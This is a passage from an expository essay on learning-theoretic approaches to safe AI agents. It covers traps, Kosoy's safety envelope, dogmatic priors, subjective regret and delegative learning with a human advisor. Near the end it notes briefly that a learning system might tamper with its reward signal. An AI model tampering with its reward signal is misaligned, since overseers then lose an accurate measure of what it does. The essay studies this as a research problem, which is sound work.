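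The optimistic prior produces this result if the search starts from peace. Suppose that keeping the peace has a regret of 0.5 if war is good, and starting a war has a regret of 1 if war is bad. With β = 10, an agent that keeps the peace gives the hypothesis that war is good a weight of less than 0.04 per cent. But the equation has another solution, in which the agent starts a war. The agent is then about 99.9 per cent sure that war is good, so starting one is the best policy under its own prior. The agent is therefore safe only if the search starts from a sensible policy.

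The critic called the proposal a hack because the agent would assume that the world is generally good to it, whereas people have specific reasons to think that particular things are safe. The critic compared this to assuming that things somehow end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity. The example of nuclear war supports the objection, because the formula alone doesn't distinguish the justified belief from the disastrous one.

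### The expanding safety envelope

Kosoy's expanding safety envelope relies on specific knowledge about which actions are safe. Each hypothesis in the prior comes with a set F of pairs, each consisting of a state and an action. Every action in F must be safe, meaning that it loses no long-term value as γ goes to 1. For every state, F must also include at least one action that is optimal for all γ close enough to 1. The agent then proceeds as follows:

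1. It chooses at random among the actions that belong to F under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If there are none, the procedure fails.
2. It eventually settles into a set of states that it keeps revisiting, and learns what its permitted actions do there.
3. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with what it has learned. Some further actions may now belong to F under all the remaining hypotheses, and these become permitted.
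4. It explores again with the larger set of actions, and continues until it has found enough safe actions for an optimal policy or can find no more.

On a panel with an accurate plate and no deadline, reading the plate is safe in both environments, but pressing A is safe only in X, so the agent reads the plate first. If the plate names A, the agent discards Y, and pressing A becomes permitted. On the original panel, the agent has no permitted actions left by the end of the minute, because pressing A, pressing B and doing nothing are each a trap in at least one environment.

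Kosoy argues that checking in advance whether the procedure will succeed takes time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and hypotheses. Under each hypothesis, the sets of states in which the agent might settle don't overlap, so there are at most as many sets to track as there are states.

Kosoy concluded from this that the optimism of algorithms such as UCRL2 works only if the agent can still recover when its rewards are lower than expected. As a general rule, she therefore recommended optimism about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss and pessimism about uncertainty that can be resolved only at great loss. On the panel with a plate, the agent can be optimistic about what it will learn from reading the plate, but should assume the worst about a button until it has done so.

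She acknowledged that an agent following this rule wouldn't be Bayes-optimal, but thought it might come close enough. It sometimes falls far short. Suppose an agent receives 1/2 at every step while it waits, and can press a button that leads to Heaven with probability 0.999 and otherwise to Hell. It can't check which before pressing. A Bayes-optimal agent presses the button, for an expected value of about 0.999. The agent with the safety envelope waits forever, because the button is a trap under one of its remaining hypotheses.

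Kosoy also hoped to apply the method to mistakes that are serious but reversible, like falling into the ditch that raised the diameter of the 20-state problem. If an agent could learn about the ditch from a safe distance, its regret bound might depend on how common such dangers are near the best path instead of on the worst possible mistake. The agent might also learn within a single episode instead of only from one episode to the next. She left open which bounds could be proved.

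*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* compares the agent with the best policy that uses only safe actions it can discover, which may be much worse than the informed optimum. The paper also points out that with a rich prior, the agent can discover new safe actions only approximately. Under AIXI's prior, for example, however often an action has proved harmless, some program describes a world that has looked the same so far but in which the next attempt is fatal. No action ever becomes certain to be safe, so a procedure that requires certainty can't start.

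Kosoy thinks that guaranteeing any kind of optimality for an agent that sometimes takes risky actions is probably intractable. She suggests a guarantee that would apply only once the agent's beliefs are close to a prior under which the step-by-step procedure works. This would cover an agent that has already learned a good deal about its world, but not the early period when it must learn those things without falling into a trap.

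### Is our world favourable?

In 2018, Kosoy hypothesized that humanity has avoided traps mainly because it happens to live in a fairly favourable environment and, on some level, knows this. It is hard for one person or a small group to ruin everything for everyone, and large numbers of people seldom agree to try the same unusual policy. She therefore compared human history, very roughly, to learning in episodes, with each life as one episode. If someone makes a fatal mistake, one episode ends and the others continue. She added that this wasn't encouraging about the risks from AI, but later described the remark as very speculative.

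The critic answered that people clearly avoid traps by thinking. Dealing with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. Avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought, and trial and error is not an option. According to the critic, people may learn the principles of good thinking from experience, but these principles then work in far more situations than learning theory can prove they will.

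Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only that the agent doesn't know its environment at first, so thinking counts as learning. She also saw no conflict between her comparison and the CFC case, since each generation can use the knowledge of earlier ones. The critic countered that if lives were like episodes in reinforcement learning, people would be born with this knowledge and wouldn't need history. Kosoy thought this took the comparison too literally. Her claim was about the kind of performance guarantee that human progress satisfies, and people can acquire old knowledge much more easily than they could rediscover it.

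She also questioned how much the CFC case proved, because CFCs never gave a small group the power to destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, people acted only after some damage was apparent. This is a fair reply, but it makes the case weak evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time. Nuclear weapons are a better example for the critic. Kosoy argued that they fit her picture too, because people already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea without starting one. She wanted to formalise the kind of environment in which such advance knowledge is consistently available.

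Kosoy also argued from the fact that life has survived so far. In billions of years, evolution has never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth, and she found this hard to explain unless it is difficult to cause a lot of destruction. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Physicists began to worry seriously about particular experiments much later, when they knew enough to identify specific dangers, such as an atomic bomb setting off a fusion reaction throughout the atmosphere. Survival so far is weaker evidence than it seems, because if an experiment had destroyed the world, nobody would be here to discuss it.

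The critic pointed out that most species have gone extinct. Life as a whole has recovered from these losses, but the critic wouldn't be satisfied with an outcome in which all humans, or 99 per cent of them, died, even if the survivors could rebuild or another intelligent species could evolve. Foreseeable technology could kill on that scale. Whether an extinction counts as irreversible therefore depends on whose values define the reward, and a world in which life as a whole can recover may still be full of traps for one species.

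The critic agreed that a theory would need some assumption about the environment, and didn't object to research on worlds where an agent can always learn about a trap before reaching it. But the critic didn't expect our world to be like that, and objected to the idea that an algorithm that works only in such worlds would be safe to run in ours.

### What makes traps avoidable

The critic did think that our universe has features that help people avoid many traps. Physical laws are the same at all places and times, so what people learn in one place applies elsewhere. The laws are also local, and most effects of a local action stay nearby and eventually dissipate, for instance as heat. The critic argued that even the butterfly effect is consistent with this, because people can treat unpredictable effects as statistical noise. The lasting effects of an earthquake are also statistical, such as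 some amount of lost production and damage to health. Small things also often behave like large ones, so people can use a city as a model of a nation.

Sometimes a small change does have a large and predictable effect, as in a computer. In such cases, the critic said, an agent often created the system and maintains it, so at least some agents can understand how it works. Agents also benefit from the knowledge and goodwill of others. Evolution has given people genes that tend to keep them alive, designers give AI systems code that they expect to be useful, and parents make their children's surroundings safe. If there are many copies of an agent, they can try different strategies, and the copies that succeed can take over the resources of those that fail.

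Kosoy found these principles reasonable overall. She interpreted locality, dissipation and the presence of many agents as special cases of a single assumption, that the environment is effectively reversible for the human species as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power. She probably meant optimisation power to measure how far a policy departs from some baseline, perhaps combined with how much computation it needs. Physics on a large scale isn't reversible, but a lasting source of usable energy such as the sun can make it effectively so. People can't reverse a fire, but they can rebuild the house that burned down. She also allowed irreversible changes that stay local, if there is enough space elsewhere.

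The condition about optimisation power matters because each learner in Kosoy's sequence applies more of it than the last. Even if the world has been effectively reversible for evolution and for most of human history, it may not be for the most powerful learners. The assumption of reversibility is least reliable for new weapons and advanced AI systems, where a mistake would matter most.

Kosoy thought the critic's point about computers went beyond reversibility, because it suggests that an agent might understand a dangerous system without first making the fatal mistake. She wasn't sure how to formalise this, or whether the assumption was justified. One possibility is to assume that an agent can work out the whole environment by studying the part it can move around in freely. But a very broad range of priors meets this condition, and she had no criterion for choosing among them.

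She also considered a principle based on analytic functions, smooth functions whose values in any small region determine their values everywhere. If the laws of an environment had this property, an agent could in principle learn about dangerous regions from experiments in a safe one. Computable environments in general don't have it, because a program can contain an "if" clause that applies only in a situation the agent has never tested. Experience elsewhere can't show what will happen in that situation.

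Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) comes closer to the critic's view that people avoid traps by thinking. It considers agents that can run programs and observe their outputs, as well as act in the outside world. Running most programs does no irreversible harm, so if the agent survives long enough, it can learn about computation by trial and error even though it can't safely learn about the world that way. It can then use what it has learned to plan better and get closer to Bayes-optimal behaviour. This would help an agent that has the evidence it needs but hasn't worked out what follows from it, though it wouldn't help at the two-button panel, where the evidence favours neither button.

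## Bayes-optimality with a fixed prior

A theorist who wants a regret bound for the two-button panel has to exclude environment X, environment Y or both. The critic in the 2018 exchange saw no reason to exclude either. An agent can keep both in its prior, accept the risk of ending up in Hell, and press the button with the better odds. If it gives X a probability of 0.7, it presses A for an expected value of 0.7, the highest any policy can achieve. Its regret is 0 in X and 1 in Y.

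Even in an unlearnable class, Bayes-optimality always picks out a policy with the best average performance under the prior, but this guarantees nothing about how the agent performs in world Y or any other single world. In a learnable class, however, the best average does imply something about performance in each world.

### From the average to each world

If a countable class of environments is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior that gives every environment in the class positive weight also learns it. The policy's Bayesian regret is no larger than that of any rule that learns the class, and its regret in an environment of weight w is at most its Bayesian regret divided by w. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy described this result as a "frequentist" justification for Bayesian agents, meaning one that holds in each environment separately.

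The proof also has to show that the learning rule's own Bayesian regret goes to zero as γ goes to 1. For any small δ, some finite set of environments has a total weight of at least 1 − δ. The other environments add at most δ to the Bayesian regret, because normalised regret never exceeds 1. The rule's regret goes to zero in each environment in the set, and because the set is finite, its total contribution does too.

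The prior doesn't affect the limit, but it strongly affects how soon the guarantee becomes useful. If the Bayesian regret is 0.001, regret is at most 0.01 in a world with a prior weight of 0.1. In a world with a weight of 0.0005, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out. Under AIXI's prior, a world that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and Bayesian regret would have to fall below that figure before the bound became useful. The proof also needs a learnable class that contains the true environment, and the class of all computable environments isn't learnable.

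### The arm that stays down

Kosoy's main objection to relying on a fixed prior is that agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds, because of what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". In her example, an agent finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to Hell. This hypothesis is simple, so a prior that favours simplicity may well give it noticeable weight.

Suppose doing nothing is worth 0.5, and lifting the arm is worth 0.6 if it is safe and 0 if it leads to Hell. If the agent gives Hell a probability of 0.2, lifting the arm is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the agent keeps the arm down. While it does so, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the probability stays at 0.2 and the agent never lifts its arm, even if lifting it is safe. It would lift the arm only if the probability of Hell were below 1/6.

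None of these values depends on γ. AIXI fails to be asymptotically optimal partly because it discounts future rewards, and testing an unlikely action gives up a few rewards now for gains that come only later. A larger γ would make more such tests worthwhile, but no value of γ would make this agent lift its arm. The example doesn't contradict the proof, because the class isn't learnable. If an agent lifts its arm with probability q, its regret is at least 0.1·(1 − q) in the safe world and at least 0.5·q in the other, and the larger of these two bounds is never below 1/12.

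Given a probability of 0.2 that lifting the arm leads to Hell, keeping it down is the right decision. The objection is to the 0.2 itself, which experience can increase. Suppose the agent initially assigns probability 0.2 to a world where lifting the arm leads to Hell, 0.2 to one where leaving it down does, and 0.6 to one where both are safe. Someone has strapped the arm down for the first hour. The agent survives, which rules out the second world and raises the probability that lifting is fatal to 0.25. The agent now trusts keeping the arm down because that is what it happened to do.

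### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a prior can make AIXI stick to almost any policy by leading it to expect disaster if it deviates. AIXI's prior depends on the programming language used to measure program length (formally, on a universal Turing machine). This choice matters little for prediction alone, because when Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence of bits, changing the language changes the bound on its errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter showed that there is no similar guarantee for an agent that acts.

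The construction of the "dogmatic prior" starts from any computable policy π, an ordinary universal prior and a small number ε. Averaging over the universal prior gives an environment ξ. A second environment, ν, behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but after the first departure from π it gives a reward of 0 forever. The dogmatic prior weights ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights never changes, and the value of following π is its value under ξ. Any other action is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its average value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as the value of doing so under ξ is above ε. With ε = 0.01, it will keep following a policy that is expected to earn only 2 per cent of the maximum reward. Even so, the dogmatic prior gives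 positive weight to every computable environment, and the agent is Bayes-optimal under it.

In a game that gives a reward for each correctly predicted bit, π might get only one bit in three right. An AIXI with the matching prior would do the same, although it could get half of them right by tossing a coin. On a row of slot machines, this AIXI could get stuck on any lever that pays something on average. However, an agent that maximizes only its next reward does learn to predict the bits, because the possibility of a later Hell doesn't affect its choices. The Bayes-optimal policy also becomes optimal in Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to every state, if its horizon grows without limit.

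Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value. Its lasting errors are about actions it doesn't take, not about what it observes.

Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent that acts for exactly m steps. The prior is based on a programming language in which the first m bits of every program are a mask that scrambles the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. All masks are equally likely, so the agent's choices do not affect its expected rewards, and every policy is Bayes-optimal. They concede that the language is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

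### Intelligence scores and Pareto optimality

AIXI by definition scores highest on the average known as Legg-Hutter intelligence. Leike and Hutter proved that the scores depend heavily on the prior. An AIXI that plans with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score is measured with an ordinary prior.

One can also keep AIXI unchanged and choose the test's prior so that AIXI scores poorly. If the prior puts a weight of 0.999 on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to Hell and every other first action leads to Heaven, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Under a suitable prior, even a policy of always doing nothing gets close to the highest possible intelligence score.

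Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't set AIXI apart, although it had seemed to do so without depending on the prior. The environments used in Leike and Hutter's proof need only finitely many states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in some much smaller classes. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of language.

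These results don't show that AIXI would be paranoid under an ordinary programming language, because Leike and Hutter designed their priors to make it fail. But it is hard to exclude the bad priors by a general rule. A rule that requires a short translation between the chosen language and some reference language can still allow a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, and the translation in the other direction is short if π is simple. As Leike and Hutter say, such a rule also just moves the problem to the choice of the reference language. So it isn't enough for an agent to be Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, because that prior may be a bad one.

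Forcing the agent to explore for a while doesn't remove this requirement. In an online discussion, *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a participant argued that an agent with a good prior would explore sensibly without being forced, while a bad prior might contain dangerous hypotheses that a learning period couldn't refute. For example, no exploration during the first 1,000 steps could refute a version of ν that starts punishing departures only after step 1,000. The participant agreed that forced exploration could be useful for priors known to become good after a certain amount of it.

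### Gaps in the ideal

A fixed prior doesn't fully determine what AIXI should maximise. Some programs in the prior stop producing output, and no algorithm can remove them all, so the probabilities of what happens next add up to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares two ways to interpret the missing probability.

The first interpretation treats the missing probability as a chance of death, with no reward afterwards. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If the reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. On the second interpretation, the program has stopped making predictions, and anything could happen next. A cautious agent then ranks policies by their value under the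 worst possible continuation. When rewards can't be negative, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, so the two interpretations agree. With more general utility functions, they can differ. The paper finds no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death.

A second gap is that AIXI treats itself as outside its environment, like a person playing a video game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied a variant called joint AIXI, which models its own actions and observations as a single sequence that one program might have produced. It updates the weight of each hypothesis according to how well the hypothesis predicts both.

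This can ruin its learning in a trivial environment, where each reward repeats the agent's last action as a 0 or a 1. Wyeth and Hutter proved that, for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of rewards goes to zero. Under AIXI's ordinary prior, that probability would stay above a fixed positive level. The harmful sequences aren't computable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose one. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's choices come from a process outside its own class of hypotheses.

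They found that rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 restores learning in deterministic environments. A more general remedy is the reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that AIQI also needs, which brings the agent's own behaviour within its class of hypotheses. The usual results in favour of Bayes-optimality assume that the prior includes the truth, which for an agent that models itself includes its own future actions. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts, predicts that many such problems can be solved within the theory of AIXI or won't arise in practice.

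### The cost of finding the best plan

An agent with a good prior still has to compute a policy. For a single known Markov decision process, it can do this in time polynomial in the number of states. With several hypotheses, it must also consider what it would learn from each action and how it would use that knowledge later. Kosoy notes that finding the exact Bayes-optimal policy is then NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses.

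A logic puzzle shows why. The puzzle has a list of variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. In the corresponding environment, the agent passes through a row of rooms, one for each variable, and chooses "true" or "false" in each. There is one hypothesis for each clause, and all are equally likely. Under a given hypothesis, the agent goes to Heaven as soon as one of its choices satisfies the corresponding clause. If none does, it goes to Hell after the last room.

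Until the agent reaches Heaven, it sees only the next room, so its plan is just a list of values for the variables. Its chance of reaching Heaven is the fraction of clauses that those values satisfy. With 50 variables and 200 clauses, there are 200 hypotheses with 52 states each, and the best policy under any one of them is obvious. But there are about 10¹⁵ plans, and finding the best one for a long-sighted agent means finding the values that satisfy the most clauses, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

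NP-hardness describes how the difficulty grows in the worst case. Many small priors are easy to handle, and many large ones have helpful structure. But an agent that must work with any prior can't rely on being exactly Bayes-optimal.

### Coming close to the best average

Kosoy therefore works with asymptotic Bayes-optimality. A learning rule πᵧ has this property if

max over π of [ Σ w(μ)·V(π, μ, γ) ] − Σ w(μ)·V(πᵧ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1

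where both sums run over all environments μ in the prior. The first term is the Bayes-optimal value and the second is the average value of the rule. In the 2018 exchange, Kosoy traced the condition to a proposition in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which uses a time scale that grows without limit in place of γ. The proposition extends the proof above to any rule that meets the condition. Such a rule learns every countable learnable class to which the prior gives full support, because the extra shortfall also vanishes.

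The condition is still meaningful when there are traps. In the arm example, a rule meets it only if the probability that the agent ever lifts its arm early enough to matter goes to zero.

Posterior sampling meets the condition in finite Markov decision processes without traps. Given what the agent knows when it draws an environment, the drawn environment and the true one have the same probability distribution. The optimal value in the drawn environment therefore equals the informed optimum on average. The agent falls short of that optimum only if its policy does worse in the true environment than in the drawn one, which requires the two to differ somewhere the policy leads. Visits there provide evidence of the difference, and without traps the agent can return until it has enough. Its Bayesian regret goes to zero as γ goes to 1. The Bayes-optimal value lies between the sampler's average value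 and the average informed optimum, so the sampler's shortfall from it also goes to zero. The agent also has to plan for only one environment at a time.

The argument fails when there are traps. Suppose the probability that lifting the arm leads to Hell is 0.9 instead of 0.2. A Bayes-optimal agent keeps the arm down and has a value of 0.5. Posterior sampling draws the safe hypothesis about once in ten rounds and then lifts the arm. If the rounds are short compared with the agent's horizon, the value of posterior sampling is only about 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and letting γ approach 1 doesn't help.

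In 2018, Kosoy believed that asymptotic Bayes-optimality was computationally feasible for certain learnable classes but not in general. She had no proof and said she would be interested in a proof or a refutation. In a later note on traps, she wrote that the central question is which natural approximations to Bayes-optimality are tractable.

The row of rooms supports her belief, at least if "feasible" means that one efficient algorithm must work for every finite prior, with a bound that grows moderately with the size of the problem. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, for puzzles with three variables in each clause, it is NP-hard to satisfy noticeably more than 7/8 of the clauses even when all of them can be satisfied. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm can always come within 0.1 of the Bayes-optimal value in these rooms. The rooms form a learnable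 class whenever the puzzle has a solution, since a single plan then reaches Heaven under every hypothesis, so even learnability doesn't make asymptotic Bayes-optimality feasible in this sense. But if the prior is fixed and computing time may grow as γ goes to 1, the agent can eventually solve the puzzle by brute force. It remains open which classes with traps allow a good approximation in a reasonable time.

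### Does a good prior need explaining?

The critic wanted something like AIXI with a suitable prior, but granted that the right prior seems hard to specify directly. Kosoy thought a theory of intelligence should do more than assume a prior. She asked why intelligent agents outcompete those that rely on instinct, and why evolution could produce general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. She argued that both facts would be easier to explain if intelligence were effective in all or most environments. If it were good only on average over some vast collection of worlds, its success in ours would look like a coincidence.

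No agent can do well in both X and Y, so requiring success in "all or most environments" is too strong if taken literally. Kosoy later claimed that any reasonable reinforcement-learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret relative to some natural prior. This standard also depends on a prior, but the prior must allow the agent to learn what it needs to know. The arm example doesn't meet that condition, because the agent's Bayesian regret is 0.08 for every γ.

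The critic replied that success in our world need not be a coincidence. Suppose there is a simple algorithm, similar to AIXI but suited to an agent that is part of its world, and a simple prior with which an animal running the algorithm does well in our world. Evolution produces animals with many different simple priors, and the animals with good ones survive. This explains well why existing animals have good priors, as long as those priors are simple enough to find. A prior that takes 20 bits to specify is one of only about a million candidates of that length. Blind trial would never find a prior that takes 1,000 bits, though selection that improves a prior in small steps might.

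Selection explains less about success in environments where no ancestor lived. Kosoy pointed out that humans evolved in a prehistoric environment and still landed on the moon. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, she argued, trial and error on one set of problems would almost never produce something that solved a much larger set. A simple general algorithm would be easier to find and would explain the wider success. Another participant preferred an intermediate view, that intelligence consists of many innovations, each somewhat useful across a fairly broad range of tasks. He compared it to the human body, which he said has no simple core but has many features that help with all sorts of physical work. Kosoy answered that the body does have a simple core of a spine, jointed limbs and fingers, and that the rest mostly adds efficiency.

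The intermediate view weakens her inference from the moon landing to a single algorithm. But on either view, a method that evolved in one place can work in another only if the two places have much in common, and selection doesn't explain why they do.

A commenter in the same exchange accepted that evolution could find a good prior, but asked why any simple prior works in our universe. Bayesian theory can't prove that one exists. The closest argument to a proof applies to agents with unlimited computing power. If the laws of physics are simple, such an agent could be born knowing them and work out the rest. There is no similar argument for agents with limited computing power, such as animals, which can't deduce a predator's habits from the laws of physics.

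Kosoy expected evolution to have found something like a rough compression of physics. This prior would have to be short enough for evolution to find, and it would have to give the true environment a high probability. It would also have to be approximately learnable, since otherwise the high probability wouldn't lead to good performance. The agent with the arm, for example, gives the safe world a probability of 0.8, but even if it lives in that world, it never benefits from giving it a high probability.

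The question about simple priors is fair, and appealing to evolution doesn't answer it. But the answer need not be a regret bound. It might start from the critic's observations about physics, such as that its laws are local and the same everywhere. An agent that already has a good prior doesn't need to know why the prior is good. The explanation matters more to a designer who has to choose a prior. The designer can't choose by comparing average values, because a dogmatic agent and a sensible one each have the highest possible average under their own prior.

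## Regret bounds as a way to pass on human knowledge and values

A designer who can't specify a good prior may still know people who have the knowledge it should contain. In the 2018 exchange, Kosoy said that regret bounds could guarantee that an advanced AI system takes on human knowledge and values, even if theorists stopped using the bounds to define intelligence.

In her 2019 paper, Kosoy argues that for any task a person can do, people already have the prior knowledge it requires. Getting this knowledge into an algorithm is difficult. Much of it is complicated or intuitive, so she prefers to let the algorithm learn from a person while it works rather than write the knowledge out as a formal specification.

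### What low regret implies

Suppose a system is clearing out a user's attic and finds a box of old letters. Some users want to keep such letters and others want to be rid of them. The system can't observe the user's utility, which is 1 if the system does what the user wants and 0 otherwise. If the system's regret is at most 0.05 with either kind of user, it must keep the letters at least 95 per cent of the time for users who want them and at most 5 per cent for users who don't. It can do this only if it has found out which kind of user it has.

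A Bayes-optimal system might not find out what its user wants. If it is 99 per cent sure that the user wants to keep the letters, and asking would reduce the payoff by 0.02, then keeping them without asking has an expected payoff of 0.99, while asking first has an expected payoff of 0.98. The system therefore doesn't ask, and a user who does not want to keep the letters gets nothing. This decision is right given the system's beliefs, so one can accept Bayes-optimality as a definition of intelligence and still want a regret bound for a system that has to learn what its user wants.

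Kosoy makes the same point in general terms in the agenda. A regret bound guarantees performance, so if performance is measured by the user's utility, the bound also guarantees alignment to some extent. This would be trivial if the system could observe that utility directly, but it often can't.

The bound still requires a learnable class. A learner on its own cannot have low regret in both versions of the two-button panel, but it can if it can ask an advisor who knows the right button. The advisor serves the same purpose as the plate beside the panel.

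### The user's knowledge as the benchmark

The user may not know the right button either. Suppose the user thinks A leads to Heaven with probability 0.9. A system that learns everything the user knows will press A, but its expected regret under the user's beliefs is still 0.1, because an agent that knew the right button would get 1 in both environments. The system can't remove this regret by learning more from the user.

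Kosoy's notion of subjective regret uses a different benchmark. It compares the system with an optimal agent that has all of the user's knowledge, instead of one that knows the true environment:

subjective regret = (highest expected utility of any policy under the user's beliefs) − (expected utility of the system's policy under the user's beliefs)

On the panel, the first term is 0.9. If the system presses A, the second term is also 0.9 and its subjective regret is zero. If it presses B, its subjective regret is 0.8.

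Subjective regret is the shortfall from Bayes-optimality with the user's beliefs as the prior, except that the system has to learn this prior from the user. It therefore brings Kosoy's approach closer to the critic's and offers a way to obtain the prior that the critic found hard to specify directly. The definition also settles how to divide uncertainty between ignorance and chance, which a theorist could otherwise do at will. It counts whatever the user knows and the system doesn't as ignorance, and whatever neither knows as chance.

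The drawback is that the system inherits the user's mistakes. If A actually leads to Hell, the system goes to Hell and incurs no subjective regret.

Kosoy thought that subjective regret could also cover rewards that nobody observes directly. For example, a user might care about the health of a forest that no one visits, and picture a world in which the forest's hidden state determines the reward. A system that learns how the user pictures the world also learns this reward. Kosoy leaned towards a general protocol in which the user and the system communicate partly in natural language. The protocol would limit how far the system's messages can depart from a trusted baseline, so that the system avoids harmful ones.

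### Delegative reinforcement learning

Kosoy proved a regret bound for a learner that, at each step, either acts or delegates the decision to an advisor. The advisor chooses from the same actions as the learner, and each action has the same effects whoever takes it. The learner then observes the advisor's choice and its result.

The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, all equally likely. Each one describes a Markov decision process and also how the advisor behaves in it. The learner then proceeds as follows:

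1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, as in posterior sampling.
2. At each step, it looks up the best long-term action under this hypothesis.
3. It checks this action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the advisor might take the action under all of them, the learner takes it. If there is a hypothesis under which the advisor never would, the learner delegates.
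4. It updates its beliefs on the new state and, if it delegated, on what the advisor did.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the one it drew, it takes only actions that pass the check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

Ordinary posterior sampling acts on whichever hypothesis it draws, which is dangerous when a single action can be fatal. The check in step 3 prevents this danger. The advisor never falls into traps, so any action it might take under the true hypothesis is safe. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, every action that passes the check is safe too.

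Suppose the advisor knows the right button on the two-button panel and presses it immediately. The learner draws environment X and would press A, but it delegates because the advisor would never press A in environment Y. The advisor presses A, which rules out Y.

Kosoy's learner can take an action in a state it has never visited if the advisor might take that action there under all the remaining hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues describe her algorithm as stricter than it is, saying that the learner takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the advisor do so there.

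### What the advisor has to be like

The theorem assumes that, in every state, the advisor takes only actions that lose no long-term value and has a probability above some fixed ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. Kosoy calls such an advisor "ε-sane".

This advisor can be very poor at the task. For example, if a machine has ten levers that are all safe to pull, an advisor who pulls them at random meets both conditions for any ε below 0.1. If one lever always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the advisor averages 0.1 per step. A learner that always delegated would get the same average, but the average reward of Kosoy's learner approaches 1 as γ goes to 1. The advisor needs to know which actions are dangerous, and the learner can work out the rest from the rewards.

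### The form of the bound

The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. When the learner delegates in step 3, it assigns probability at least η to a hypothesis under which the advisor takes the action with probability above ε, and at least η to hypotheses under which the advisor never takes it. Observing the advisor therefore yields information of at least order η·ε. The learner's initial uncertainty is only ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(η·ε). With 16 hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,800, ignoring constants.

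A higher η means fewer delegations but a greater risk of discarding the truth. The proof bounds this risk by η·(N − 1), or 15 per cent in the example. The learner also loses some reward when it changes plans between intervals and when it follows a wrong hypothesis before rejecting it. Longer intervals reduce the first loss and increase the second. Kosoy balances these losses by letting η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For γ close enough to 1, the normalised regret under every hypothesis is then below

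C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and t is roughly the cost of a non-fatal mistake, measured in steps of full reward and averaged over the hypotheses. With high probability, the number of delegations is at most of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on regret halves and the bound on delegations doubles, so the bound on the advisor's share of decisions falls to an eighth. But the regret bound is informative only at very long horizons. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 0.1, t = 10 and C = 1, it falls below 1 only when 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 500 million steps.

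The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The designer also has to choose η and T in advance for a particular γ, so the same learner has no guarantee if the horizon turns out to be longer. The reward function is the same under every hypothesis, so the learner's goal is specified from the start. The theorem therefore shows how to pass on knowledge of dangers, but not how to pass on values.

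### Learning without a reward

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* addresses values more directly. The learner observes no reward and must infer what the advisor wants from what the advisor does. Regret is still measured as lost utility for the advisor, so low regret implies that the learner has inferred enough about what the advisor wants.

The bound for the version without rewards requires a better advisor, one who at every step is more likely to take the best action than any other. In the version with rewards, a small probability of taking it is enough. Suppose an advisor with three options takes the best one 30 per cent of the time, the second-best 40 per cent and the worst 30 per cent. If all three are safe, a learner that sees rewards can discover which is best. Without rewards, it would conclude that the advisor prefers the second-best, because the advisor's behaviour is its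 only evidence and an advisor who really did prefer that option might behave exactly the same way.

Giving the learner a reward signal avoids this problem but creates others. Kosoy notes that people would struggle to produce a signal that reflected everything they care about. If the goal is distant, the signal may contain almost no information until the system reaches it. The system might also tamper with the signal.

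### Tampering as a trap

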